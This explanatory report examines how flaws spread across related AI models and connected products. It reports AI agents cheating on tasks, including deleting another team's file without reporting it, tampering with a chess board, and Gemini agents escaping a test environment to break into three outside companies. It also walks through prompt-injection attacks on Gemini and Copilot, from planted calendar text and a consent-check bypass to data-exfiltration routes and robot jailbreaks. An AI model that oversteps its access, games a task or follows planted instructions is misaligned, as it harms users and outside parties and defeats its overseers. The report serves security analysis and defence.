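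Product versions may not inherit a shared model's filters. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training and inference-time safeguards, which operate while the model is answering, under separate headings. A version built from Argon's weights keeps the effects of Argon's training, but it has the safeguards only if the product runs them.

### Students of one teacher share more weaknesses

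Distillation need not copy any weights, so the new model, the student, might pick up its teacher's skills without the teacher's exact weak points. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues tested this in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) by counting how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group of models. In their main tests on language models, an attack was a string of odd-looking text that made a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

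The usual measures miss shared weaknesses. An attack success rate describes each model separately, and a transfer rate follows a single attack from one model to others. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) instead describes the group:

SAR = (fewest attacks that together break at least a fraction 1 − δ of the models) ÷ M

M is the number of models, and δ is the fraction of them that the attacker can fail to break. With eight models and a δ of 0, the attacks have to break all eight. SAR is then 1/8, or 0.125, if one string breaks them all, and 1 if each model requires a different string. SAR is also 1, by definition, if no set of attacks breaks enough of the models.

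Finding the smallest set of attacks is too slow in practice. The researchers therefore search for a string that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. This can overestimate the number of attacks needed but never underestimate it. They also prove that, for eight models, the count is at most 1 + ln 8, or about 3.1, times the true minimum if every search finds the best available string.

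In the first experiment, twenty small networks of varied design learned to read handwritten digits from labels that one teacher model had given to 240,000 images. Afterwards, it took substantially fewer attacks to break 85% of the networks, although attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before.

The researchers fine-tuned two groups of language models on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, then on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus (the paper gives the version as both 4.5 and 4.6). One group had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers.

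| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Group of six | Group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 3.26 | 5.41 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 | 3.07 | 4.07 |
| After Claude Opus as well | 1.73 | 3.82 |

DeepSeek's text caused most of the damage in the more varied group, and Claude's caused most of it in the other. In a third group, of ten small models, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% after distillation, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Some of the drop in SAR therefore probably came from individual models becoming easier to break.

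The study compares models before and after fine-tuning, so part of the effect could come from fine-tuning in general, whatever the teacher. The attackers could also see the models' weights, which outsiders can't do with Gemini. Distillation increased the overlap in the models' weaknesses, but they didn't all share one weak point. Even after both rounds, breaking all eight took nearly four attacks on average. Versions inside one company probably overlap more than these groups did, since they may also share pretraining data and safety training.

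### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a teacher model's bad habits even when developers filter the teacher's output before training on it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student on them, and the student began to name the same animal as its favorite. This happened when the two models came from the same base model, but Dubiński and colleagues note that it did not happen when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

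A simplified version of the mathematics explains why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ that makes it name owls. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any training example, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training to shrink the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, we multiply the two:

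Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

When a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step on the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. This is true even if the change was a new preference for owls and the training examples have nothing to do with owls. The overlap between the two models' changes is proportional to a square, which cannot be negative. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to weight changes, and the guarantee no longer holds.

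Some transfer may still happen without the guarantee. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, mostly using Pythia, a family of small open models. They counted how often a student was more likely to name the target animal than any of the control students were. The control students had learned from a teacher without the preference.

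| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Neither family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

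Other teams report similar gaps between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats produced a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

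Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even between identical models. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the LoRA correction and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference while training all the weights, so LoRA is not strictly necessary, but their model had only 160 million weights.

Students can also pick up traits more serious than a favorite animal. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the software, for example by overwriting the board. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Students of teachers without the cheating habit tried to cheat in at most 7.3%. In another test, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student learned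 the rule from number sequences and followed it 23.5% of the time, though that training contained neither French nor names. Both experiments used the same base model for teacher and student, and the students never showed the traits as often as their teachers did.

In the Gemini family, this effect is most likely between close relatives, such as successive Flash models that Google builds on one another. It is less likely in Gemma, which learned from Gemini's output but did not start from its weights. The effect also depends heavily on the method of distillation. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word, a common technique for which they give an earlier version of Gemma as an example. With this method, a few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, passed on about 90% as much of the teacher's preference as 20,000 texts did. A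 developer who filters only the text would miss traits passed on through those probabilities.

### Varied training and habits that work everywhere

When developers reward a result in reinforcement learning, traits that tend to accompany it can also become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. The paper replaces reproductive success with reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The equation accurately described how patterns of activity inside the model changed, even though the reward did not depend on them.

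*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that if the amount of computing stays fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. If a model makes 10,000 practice attempts split evenly across ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 environments, the trick has only ten chances, while a strategy that works everywhere still has 10,000.

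Some strategies of that kind are welcome, such as rereading the request before answering. A less welcome one is to work out what the grader wants and supply it, whether or not it helps the user. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, this reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that later versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader than earlier versions did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

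This paragraph is inference, since neither van der Weij's framework nor the toy model is about product lines. If the prediction holds, a model trained on tasks as varied as search, coding, office work and robot planning would be more likely than a specialist to learn general habits, and every product built on it would inherit them. Separate reinforcement learning for each product would make such habits less likely, but it would cost more and might lose some useful general skills.

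### A family name does not guarantee similar behavior

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example of cheating, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

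The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so each model gets at least 125 runs. The gap between Neon and 3.8 Flash is too wide to plausibly be chance. The difference between Neon and Hydrogen is less certain, because a few unusual scenarios could account for much of it. OpenAI's family was more uniform, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%.

Gemini models cheat at very different rates, but they may still share a flaw. In the previous section's terms, these figures give each model's p but not ρ. Neon and 3.8 Flash would both cheat in about 5% of paired runs if they cheated independently, and in 8% if Neon cheated only where 3.8 Flash did. Results for each scenario would help distinguish these cases and would show whether Google's later training removed a habit or only made it rarer.

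### Three incidents, three different layers

In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, the feature produced answers recommending eating rocks and putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. The rock advice came from a satirical article that another website had republished, and the glue advice came from a joke on a forum. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that Overviews had misread some questions and web pages, and that there was sometimes little good material on odd questions. Google responded with more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from users' posts.

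In Reid's account, the fault lay mainly in the search tools and the rules for choosing sources, so a chatbot without them would not share it. She stressed that Overviews work differently from chatbots. But the model also failed to recognise a joke once it had the page. A Gemini product given the same page could have made the same mistake, even if it had not searched for pizza advice itself.

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that ran before the model, not the model itself. It said that for 16 hours the code had given Grok old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering, and Grok had answered extremist posts with extremist replies. If xAI was right, a product that used the same weights without that code would not have had this fault. The company's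 account is plausible, but a model with firmer training might have refused to follow such instructions that far. If so, every product using Grok's model would share that weakness.

The episode did spread to another version. Users found that Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes gave its surname as Hitler. xAI explained that the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found the jokes about the earlier posts. The failure therefore reached Grok 4 through the internet and did not need to pass through weights or instructions.

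The 2026 case happened in a test, before any product was involved. *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing* (Collins, 2026) reports Google's disclosure that Gemini agents broke out of a test environment during a capture-the-flag exercise, where the aim is to break into practice computers and find a hidden piece of text. The agents guessed passwords and got into the systems of three outside companies.

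The incident was a failure of containment, which belongs to the layer of tools and permissions. A Gemini product that can't reach other computers could not repeat the break-in, but an agent with broad network access might, because improving one test's containment doesn't change a model's tendency to go outside its task. The incident doesn't show how strong that tendency is in consumer products, which have different instructions and permissions.

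### Robots

Robots are the hardest case because a robot model may produce movements instead of sentences. Developers commonly take a vision-language model, which handles images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs motor commands. The robot's ability to recognise a cup comes largely from the parent model, and some of its errors presumably do too. The parent model's refusals are less likely to carry over, because the new training rewards completed movements and a motor command has no equivalent of "I can't help with that" unless developers add one.

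In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones, Robey and colleagues looked for inherited weaknesses in robot models. They adapted a method for attacking chatbots and found that text added once, at the start of a task, could steer commonly used robot models to any action they were able to produce. The effect often lasted as the task went on. The text did not have to mention harm, so a filter for dangerous requests could easily miss it. The general weakness had carried over, but because the researchers searched for new strings on the robot models themselves, their results don't show that a string that works on the parent model would also work on the robot.

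A robot inherits a model's flaws more directly when an ordinary language model plans its actions in words. In 2024 Robey and colleagues used chatbot-style jailbreaks on three systems, including a commercial robot dog and a wheeled robot with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. They got all three to accept harmful tasks.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, is a planner of this sort. It resisted fewer robot-targeted jailbreaks than Argon, but the comparison doesn't show why, because Argon is both newer and not specialised for robots. One would have to give 3.5 Flash the same test to tell whether the robotics training weakened ER 2 or Flash was already weak.

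In 2025 Google researchers released ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an action is safe in context, drawn partly from hospital reports of injuries. They also gave models written rules of conduct, and with the best of these rules, the models' judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time. Later that year, Google described several layers of protection for Gemini Robotics 1.5: the model reasons about safety before acting, its conversations follow the general Gemini safety policies, and separate systems on the robot handle dangers such as collisions.

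Those onboard systems matter because they don't necessarily share the model's flaws. A collision detector can stop an arm that is about to hit someone, whatever mistake the model has made, but it can't detect that the arm is pouring bleach into a drinking glass. Errors like this can also pass between models with different weights. When ER follows the overall task and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controls the arms, ER could give 2.5 an instruction based on a mistake it inherited from Flash, and 2.5 could carry out that instruction exactly as given.

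## Attacks that pass between connected products

A robot can act on another model's mistake without anyone intending it. An attacker can deliberately set up a similar chain by planting text in one product for an assistant to act on in another. Many of these attacks depend more on the assistant's permissions than on the shared model.

### Shared weakness and shared access

If an attacker finds wording that makes one model ignore its rules, every product that runs the model may be vulnerable to it, and so may versions that inherited the weakness through training. The products do not need to be connected, but the attacker has to get the wording into each of them.

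Shared access is an assistant's ability to read data or take actions in several products through one user account. It lets an attacker get in through one product and do damage in another. For example, a stranger might send a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, and the assistant would read them when the user asks about their day. If the assistant follows the instructions, it might open a window in the user's home through their home-automation account.

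This attack could work even if the calendar, the home system and the assistant each ran on a different supplier's model. The calendar would store the invitation like any other, and the home system would accept the command because it came from the owner's account. Only the assistant's model would have to make a mistake, so the attack would work just as well if the calendar and the home system contained no AI.

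The number of possible attack routes grows quickly as products are connected. If an assistant reads text from outsiders in five products and can act in six, there are up to 30 routes from a product it reads to a product it acts in. Connecting one more messaging app that outsiders can write to adds up to six more. Ten separate assistants, each confined to its own product, would have no routes between products, even if they all ran on identical weights.

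| | Shared weakness | Shared access |
|---|---|---|
| What links the products | The same model, or closely related ones | One assistant with permissions in several products |
| What the attacker has to do | Deliver the attack to each product | Get text into one product that the assistant reads |
| Effect of giving each product a different model | The attack may work on fewer products | None, if the assistant's own model still makes the mistake |
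| Effect of removing a permission | Less damage in that product | Closes every route that needs the permission |

Some attacks pass between products owned by different companies. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack that began with a public issue (a bug report) on Microsoft's GitHub and ended with editing rights over a Google Cloud project. A Google tool that lets Gemini work on GitHub projects connected the two. The attack also needed a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools, so Gemini's mistake was only one of several failures.

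### How prompt injection works

Most of these attacks use prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email, web page or file and a model treats it as instructions. For example, an attacker might email a user who later asks the assistant to summarize the day's messages. The product's software fetches those messages, including the attacker's, and adds them to the system prompt and the user's request. The model processes all of this together and may follow the attacker's text. If it does, it requests a tool call, which the software runs with the user's permissions. The tool might send a message, change a setting or load a web address containing private data.

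The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can largely prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues explain in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that a language model cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data. The system prompt, the request and the email all reach it as one sequence. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out.

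The planted instruction may be one the model would normally follow, such as opening a window, which is a legitimate request when it comes from the owner. Brodt and colleagues therefore separate injection from jailbreaking, which an attacker needs only if the model's training or instructions would otherwise block the action. Better refusals would do little to stop an attack that uses only permitted actions.

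The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) expects data theft to be a problem whenever a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. He had already seen such attacks in a dozen products. None of the three conditions refers to a particular model, and a company can remove any one of them by changing permissions. An attack that only opens a window doesn't need a way to send data out.

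Brodt and colleagues examined 36 prominent studies and incidents. In at least 15 of them (21 according to the abstract), the attack went through four or more of seven stages resembling those of conventional malware, such as persistence in memory and movement into other applications. Because the researchers chose prominent cases, these numbers do not indicate how often attacks get that far.

### Fourteen attacks on Gemini assistants

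*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025), the best-known study of attacks on Google's assistants, described 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant. The attacks started from emails, calendar invitations or shared documents. The attacker needed the victim's email address but no special equipment, and the victim only had to ask the assistant an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar. The researchers used their own accounts.

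At the time, a main model planned each task and gave parts of it to agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. To separate these agents, Google allowed only the main model to start one and kept each agent's working context private, so that only its answer went back to the main model. This did not stop the attack, because the planted text reached the main model in the calendar agent's answer. The text instructed the main model to wait for the user's next reply, such as a thank-you, and then start a different agent.

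Five of the scenarios stayed within the assistant or the calendar: abusive speech, spam, phishing, disinformation and changes to appointments. Of the other nine, three operated windows, a boiler and lights in a home. Six used the phone's browser or Zoom to download a file, locate the victim, stream video of them, steal meeting titles, steal email subject lines, or spread a worm that mails itself to new victims. The researchers did not carry out every scenario from start to finish. For disinformation they relied on an earlier demonstration by others, and they described the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

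In the study, similar planted text worked against several Gemini assistants, which is a shared weakness. The effects in the home and in Zoom came from shared access, since a boiler has no language model and Zoom belongs to another company.

### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from car cybersecurity that combines a grade for impact with a grade for likelihood. Impact is the worst result in any of four areas: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, in which a higher score means an easier attack. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and what the victim has to do. For most of the attacks, the descriptions in the text give:

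(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A grid then combines the two grades, rating video streaming, opening windows, email theft and the worm as critical, two other scenarios as very high and four as high. That is ten of 14 scenarios, or 71%. The published figure is 73%, which matches 11 of 15, probably because the paper's table has two rows for video streaming, one for each attack route.

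"Very likely" here means the attack is easy, not that it happens often. None of the six scores measures how often the model follows the planted text. Averaging the scores also lets easy steps offset a nearly impossible one, although a real attacker has to complete every step.

The researchers then estimated the risk if Google adopted five defences together, including stricter separation of agents, checks on their input and output, and user confirmation. They assumed that an attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The ratings fell to between very low and medium. But they had not tested this combination, and the new average depends heavily on their assumptions:

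(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17

The limit for "unlikely" is an average of 1.2. If any one score were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, or "moderately likely", and the six most serious risks would return to high on the grid.

### Getting past the first repairs

One of the three authors, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, soon tested the defences that Google had installed. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how he used a new route, the phone notifications that Gemini can read aloud. The planted text could arrive through WhatsApp, Slack or an ordinary text message, none of which has to use a Google model.

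The earlier trick of waiting for the user's reply now failed every time. Yair concluded from his experiments that a security check was comparing the reply with Gemini's last question. He therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a way the victim would not notice. In one version, it asked in a foreign language, then asked a harmless question in English. The victim answered "yes" to the English question, and the check accepted this as consent to the foreign-language request.

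Yair could again open windows and start a Zoom video stream. He could also save a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task, which the first study had not achieved. Because the memory belongs to the user's account, text received on a phone might affect what Gemini does on a computer or smart speaker. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique outside research.

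This result casts doubt on the low ratings after mitigation. Google stated on 26 June 2025 that it had deployed its defences against the invitation attacks, and Yair reported the new method 52 days later. Google's defences were not exactly the five in the study, so this is not a direct test of the estimate, but the new attack did not require the powerful processors assumed in the estimate. Bypassing one shared check also reopened nearly all the earlier effects, from spam to control of home devices, which shows that a central defence can become a shared weakness.

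### Three flaws found by Tenable

In September 2025 the security company Tenable published three more Gemini flaws, all of which Google had already fixed. Every prompt injection involves a model that follows the wrong instructions and a product that lets it act on them. For each flaw, the question is whether it would have been better to stop the attack in the model or in the product.

Gemini Cloud Assist helps administrators run systems on Google Cloud. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes how an outsider could send a customer's public web service a request with instructions in the field that normally identifies the visitor's browser. The service recorded the field in its logs. When an administrator asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the summary contained the attacker's phishing link. *The Trifecta* also notes that an attacker might use Cloud Assist's permissions to search for badly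 protected cloud resources and put the results in a link.

The main problem was how much access the product gave to text from strangers. Logs are full of such text, and it could influence a reply with working links in it. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the product team responded by no longer turning web addresses in log summaries into links. That closed the phishing route without a new model, though the model could presumably still misread a log.

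An attack using the flaw in Search personalisation began when someone visited a malicious website. The site secretly added searches to the visitor's Google history, and Gemini later used them as background for its answers. The planted searches contained instructions to put the visitor's saved information or location into a link, which would send the data to the attacker if the visitor clicked it. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* attributes the flaw to Gemini's inability to tell real searches from planted ones, and reports that Google rolled back the vulnerable model.

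Of the three flaws, this is the only one caused mainly by the model. The feature exists to read a person's search history, so removing that access would have removed the feature. Changing the model reduced the immediate risk. Access still contributed, because websites could write to that history too easily.

The third flaw was in the tool Gemini uses to open web pages. An attacker could make it open a page on the attacker's server, using an address that contained the user's saved information. Gemini resisted a plain request to do this, but the researchers succeeded after studying its displayed reasoning and copying the form of its internal tool commands. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* notes that the tool did not ask the user for confirmation or adequately check the destination.

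The problem was again the model's access. The model initially resisted, which shows that training can help, but a tool that cannot send saved information to unknown sites would protect that information even when the model makes a mistake. Google's fix now blocks such transfers when the instruction comes from planted text.

Where a company makes a repair is only partial evidence of where the fault lay. Companies change whatever they can change fastest, and hiding a link is easier than teaching a model to ignore every misleading log entry.

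### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, runs mainly on OpenAI's models but has had similar problems. The latest case became public on 3 December 2026, when *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three attacks found by Cato AI Labs. An attacker sent an email, which the victim did not have to open. The next time the victim asked an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

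Copilot could leak confidential data in three ways. It could put the data in the address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing service then fetched from the attacker's server. It could save a document with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's background systems later opened that link. It could also run a program that sent the data directly, because the researchers had found a way around the barrier meant to keep Copilot's code off the network.

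All three attacks relied on the same mistake by Copilot, and Microsoft's injection filters blocked none of them. But data could leave through an image service, a document system or a code runner, and closing one route did not close the others. Microsoft fixed the code runner on 17 September and the image route on 15 November. Cato knows of no customers affected by the attacks.

Copilot's earlier flaws suggest that fixing one attack route at a time doesn't protect it for long. Members of the same research team disclosed a similar attack, EchoLeak, in June 2025. A year later, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) described SearchLeak, which could expose email and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, an attack that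 combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory. According to Faisal, the ReLeak researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made."

### Google's central defences

In its reply to Nassi and colleagues, printed in their paper, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although most had worked on real accounts. It also thanked the researchers for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack." Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter treatment of links, and classifier models to detect malicious instructions. It had also rerun the original attacks and tried many variations.

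Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the system more fully. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated testing, outside researchers and public reports. Security staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new, assign it to the teams responsible and enter it in a central catalogue. Google then generates variants of the attack to train and test its defences. It measures the effect of a defence by running simulated attacks with and without it on several Workspace apps, including Gmail and Docs.

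Google can update some defences faster than others. A central "policy engine" holds rules about confirmations, links and which tools may follow one another. Engineers can change these rules by updating a configuration, for example to block text that matches a known attack. Gavish calls such changes "point fixes" and says they take effect faster than retraining a model. Google also retrains its classifiers, rewrites the instructions for defences that use language models, and trains Gemini itself to ignore planted commands. Gavish says that training Gemini this way has made attacks succeed less often, but gives no figures and does not expect a permanent solution to prompt injection.

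The layers suit different problems. Training Gemini or a common classifier addresses a shared weakness and may help every product that uses it. Rules about tools address shared access and apply whichever model made the request. A narrow text rule is the quickest to write but probably the easiest to evade, since an attacker can rephrase the instruction.

### How long the repairs took

A central fix can protect many products at once, but only after someone has confirmed the problem and designed the fix. The published dates allow a rough comparison. Microsoft received the reports of the Copilot flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so each flaw has a range.

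| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Cloud Assist | 19 December 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 76 | Links in log summaries |
| Gemini invitations and emails | 22 February 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | At most 124 | Confirmations, links, classifiers |
| Gemini Search personalisation | 4 April 2025 | By 25 July 2025 | At most 112 | Version of the model |
| Gemini browsing tool | 16 April 2025 | 18 June 2025 | 63 | Data the tool may send |
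| Gemini phone notifications | 17 August 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 89 | Classifier |
| Copilot code runner | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28–50 | Microsoft's servers |
| Copilot documents | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83–105 | Microsoft's servers |
| Copilot images | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87–109 | Microsoft's servers |

Every Google repair with an exact date took at least two months. Of the three flaws Tenable found, the one that led to a change of model probably took the longest to fix. This fits Gavish's claim about speed, but it is only one case.

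Most of the delay seems to come before a repair starts reaching users. Google confirmed the Cloud Assist flaw on 2 January 2025, was rolling out the solution by 25 February and declared it fixed on 5 March. For the browsing tool, Google set the severity level 50 days after the report and finished the repair 13 days later. Central distribution can shorten only the last step, though a central catalogue might shorten the earlier ones by making it easier to match a new report to an old one and send it to the right team. Google's repairs in the table all predate Gavish's April 2026 account, so they don't show how fast the present system is.

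The dates may also make Google look slower than it would be in an emergency. Researchers had agreed to keep the details private, and there is no sign that criminals were using the flaws. In the invitation case, Google asked for 90 days. During an attack, engineers could add a crude rule first and design a better one later.

Even a slow central repair can be worth waiting for when products share access. Suppose ten product teams each need between 30 and 120 days to repair their own entrance, with every duration equally likely. The average is 75 days, but the slowest of the ten will take about 112 on average (30 + 90 × 10/11), and an attacker can use whichever entrance is still open. A central repair that took 89 days would be slower than a typical team but would close the last entrance about three weeks sooner.

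That advantage disappears if the central repair is wrong. A rule that blocks an attack in Gmail may also block a security newsletter that quotes it, and a faulty update can disable every product that depends on the filter, as happened on Vertex AI in February 2026. A staged rollout would limit the damage but leave most users exposed in the meantime. A few hours of testing may be a reasonable compromise when criminals are already using an attack, but the rollout can be much slower if only the flaw's discoverers know about it.

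## How a shared flaw could lead to catastrophe

A repair that takes two or three months may be tolerable when a flaw exposes calendars and no criminal knows about it. It would be far too slow if the flaw could destroy a country's medical records or stop its payments. The case that one model family could cause harm on that scale has five premises:

1. One model family holds many important roles in a company. It writes and reviews code, runs cloud agents, assists users and controls machines.
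2. A flaw in the family can stay hidden in testing and appear in many of these roles at once.
3. Checks that rely on the same family may miss the flaw.
4. The joint failure exceeds what the company and its users can repair in time.
5. The resulting harm is catastrophic.

Here, "catastrophe" means thousands of deaths, or damage that takes a whole country years to recover from.

The conclusion follows only if a single flaw satisfies premises 2 to 5. Evidence that some flaws escape testing and that others take months to repair does not show that any flaw does both. But the premises are not independent, because a flaw that got past testing is more likely than most to get past later checks, which often test for the same things.

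### Premise 1: one family holds many roles

In April 2026, Pichai said AI was writing 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). There may never be a newer figure, because Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reported in October that Pichai no longer considers the percentage relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

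*Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated* gives figures for other companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools.

| Company or group | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Snap | 65% | New code that AI generated |
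| Meta | 65% of engineers | Target for 2026: engineers who use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit |
| Microsoft | 95% | Its technology chief's prediction for all code within five years |
| Sonar's respondents | 42% on average | Their own estimate of code that AI generated or significantly assisted in 2025 |

The figures are not comparable, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

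Unlike most of what a model produces, code keeps running after the model is withdrawn. If Google withdrew Gemini 4 Hydrogen, AI Overviews would stop using it at once, but every program Hydrogen had written would keep running, defects included. Some of those programs run in products that contain no AI, and these products would not appear on a list of products that call Gemini.

Agents also help make the next model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents control an undisclosed share of the lab's computing power and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini. Its source is Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development. He also said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, is still far away.

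The 75% figure makes Google look more dependent on one family than it is, because new code is a small part of any old company's software. If a codebase grows by 10% in a year and AI writes 75% of the additions, AI has written about 7% of the total by year's end. That code also may not all come from Gemini. Google's engineers use Gemini, but some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, which cites Business Insider. "Gemini" also covers many versions with different training, so the models in its four roles do not necessarily share a flaw.

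Even so, premise 1 is broadly true of Google. It is less true of Microsoft and Amazon, which buy models from several suppliers.

### Premise 2: a flaw escapes testing and appears in many roles

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had found the model's manner slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update to everyone.

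The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, gives reasons to expect more such cases. In one study it describes, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A model might also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Google covers this possibility, along with deliberate underperformance, in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

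The same review calls widespread reliance on a few models a source of "single points of failure". It argues that because these models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it and harm several sectors at once. This variety of uses also makes it very hard to test a model thoroughly before release.

The passage cites nine works but describes no incident in which this happened and gives no estimate of how likely it is. A chart beside it shows that 64.5% of notable models developed in 2024 came from the United States, but it doesn't show how many hospitals or banks depend on any one model. Numbers are scarce because, according to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), researchers have no established method for modelling the effects of a single point of failure in AI. The claim is a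 reasonable inference from how companies use these models, but nobody has measured the risk.

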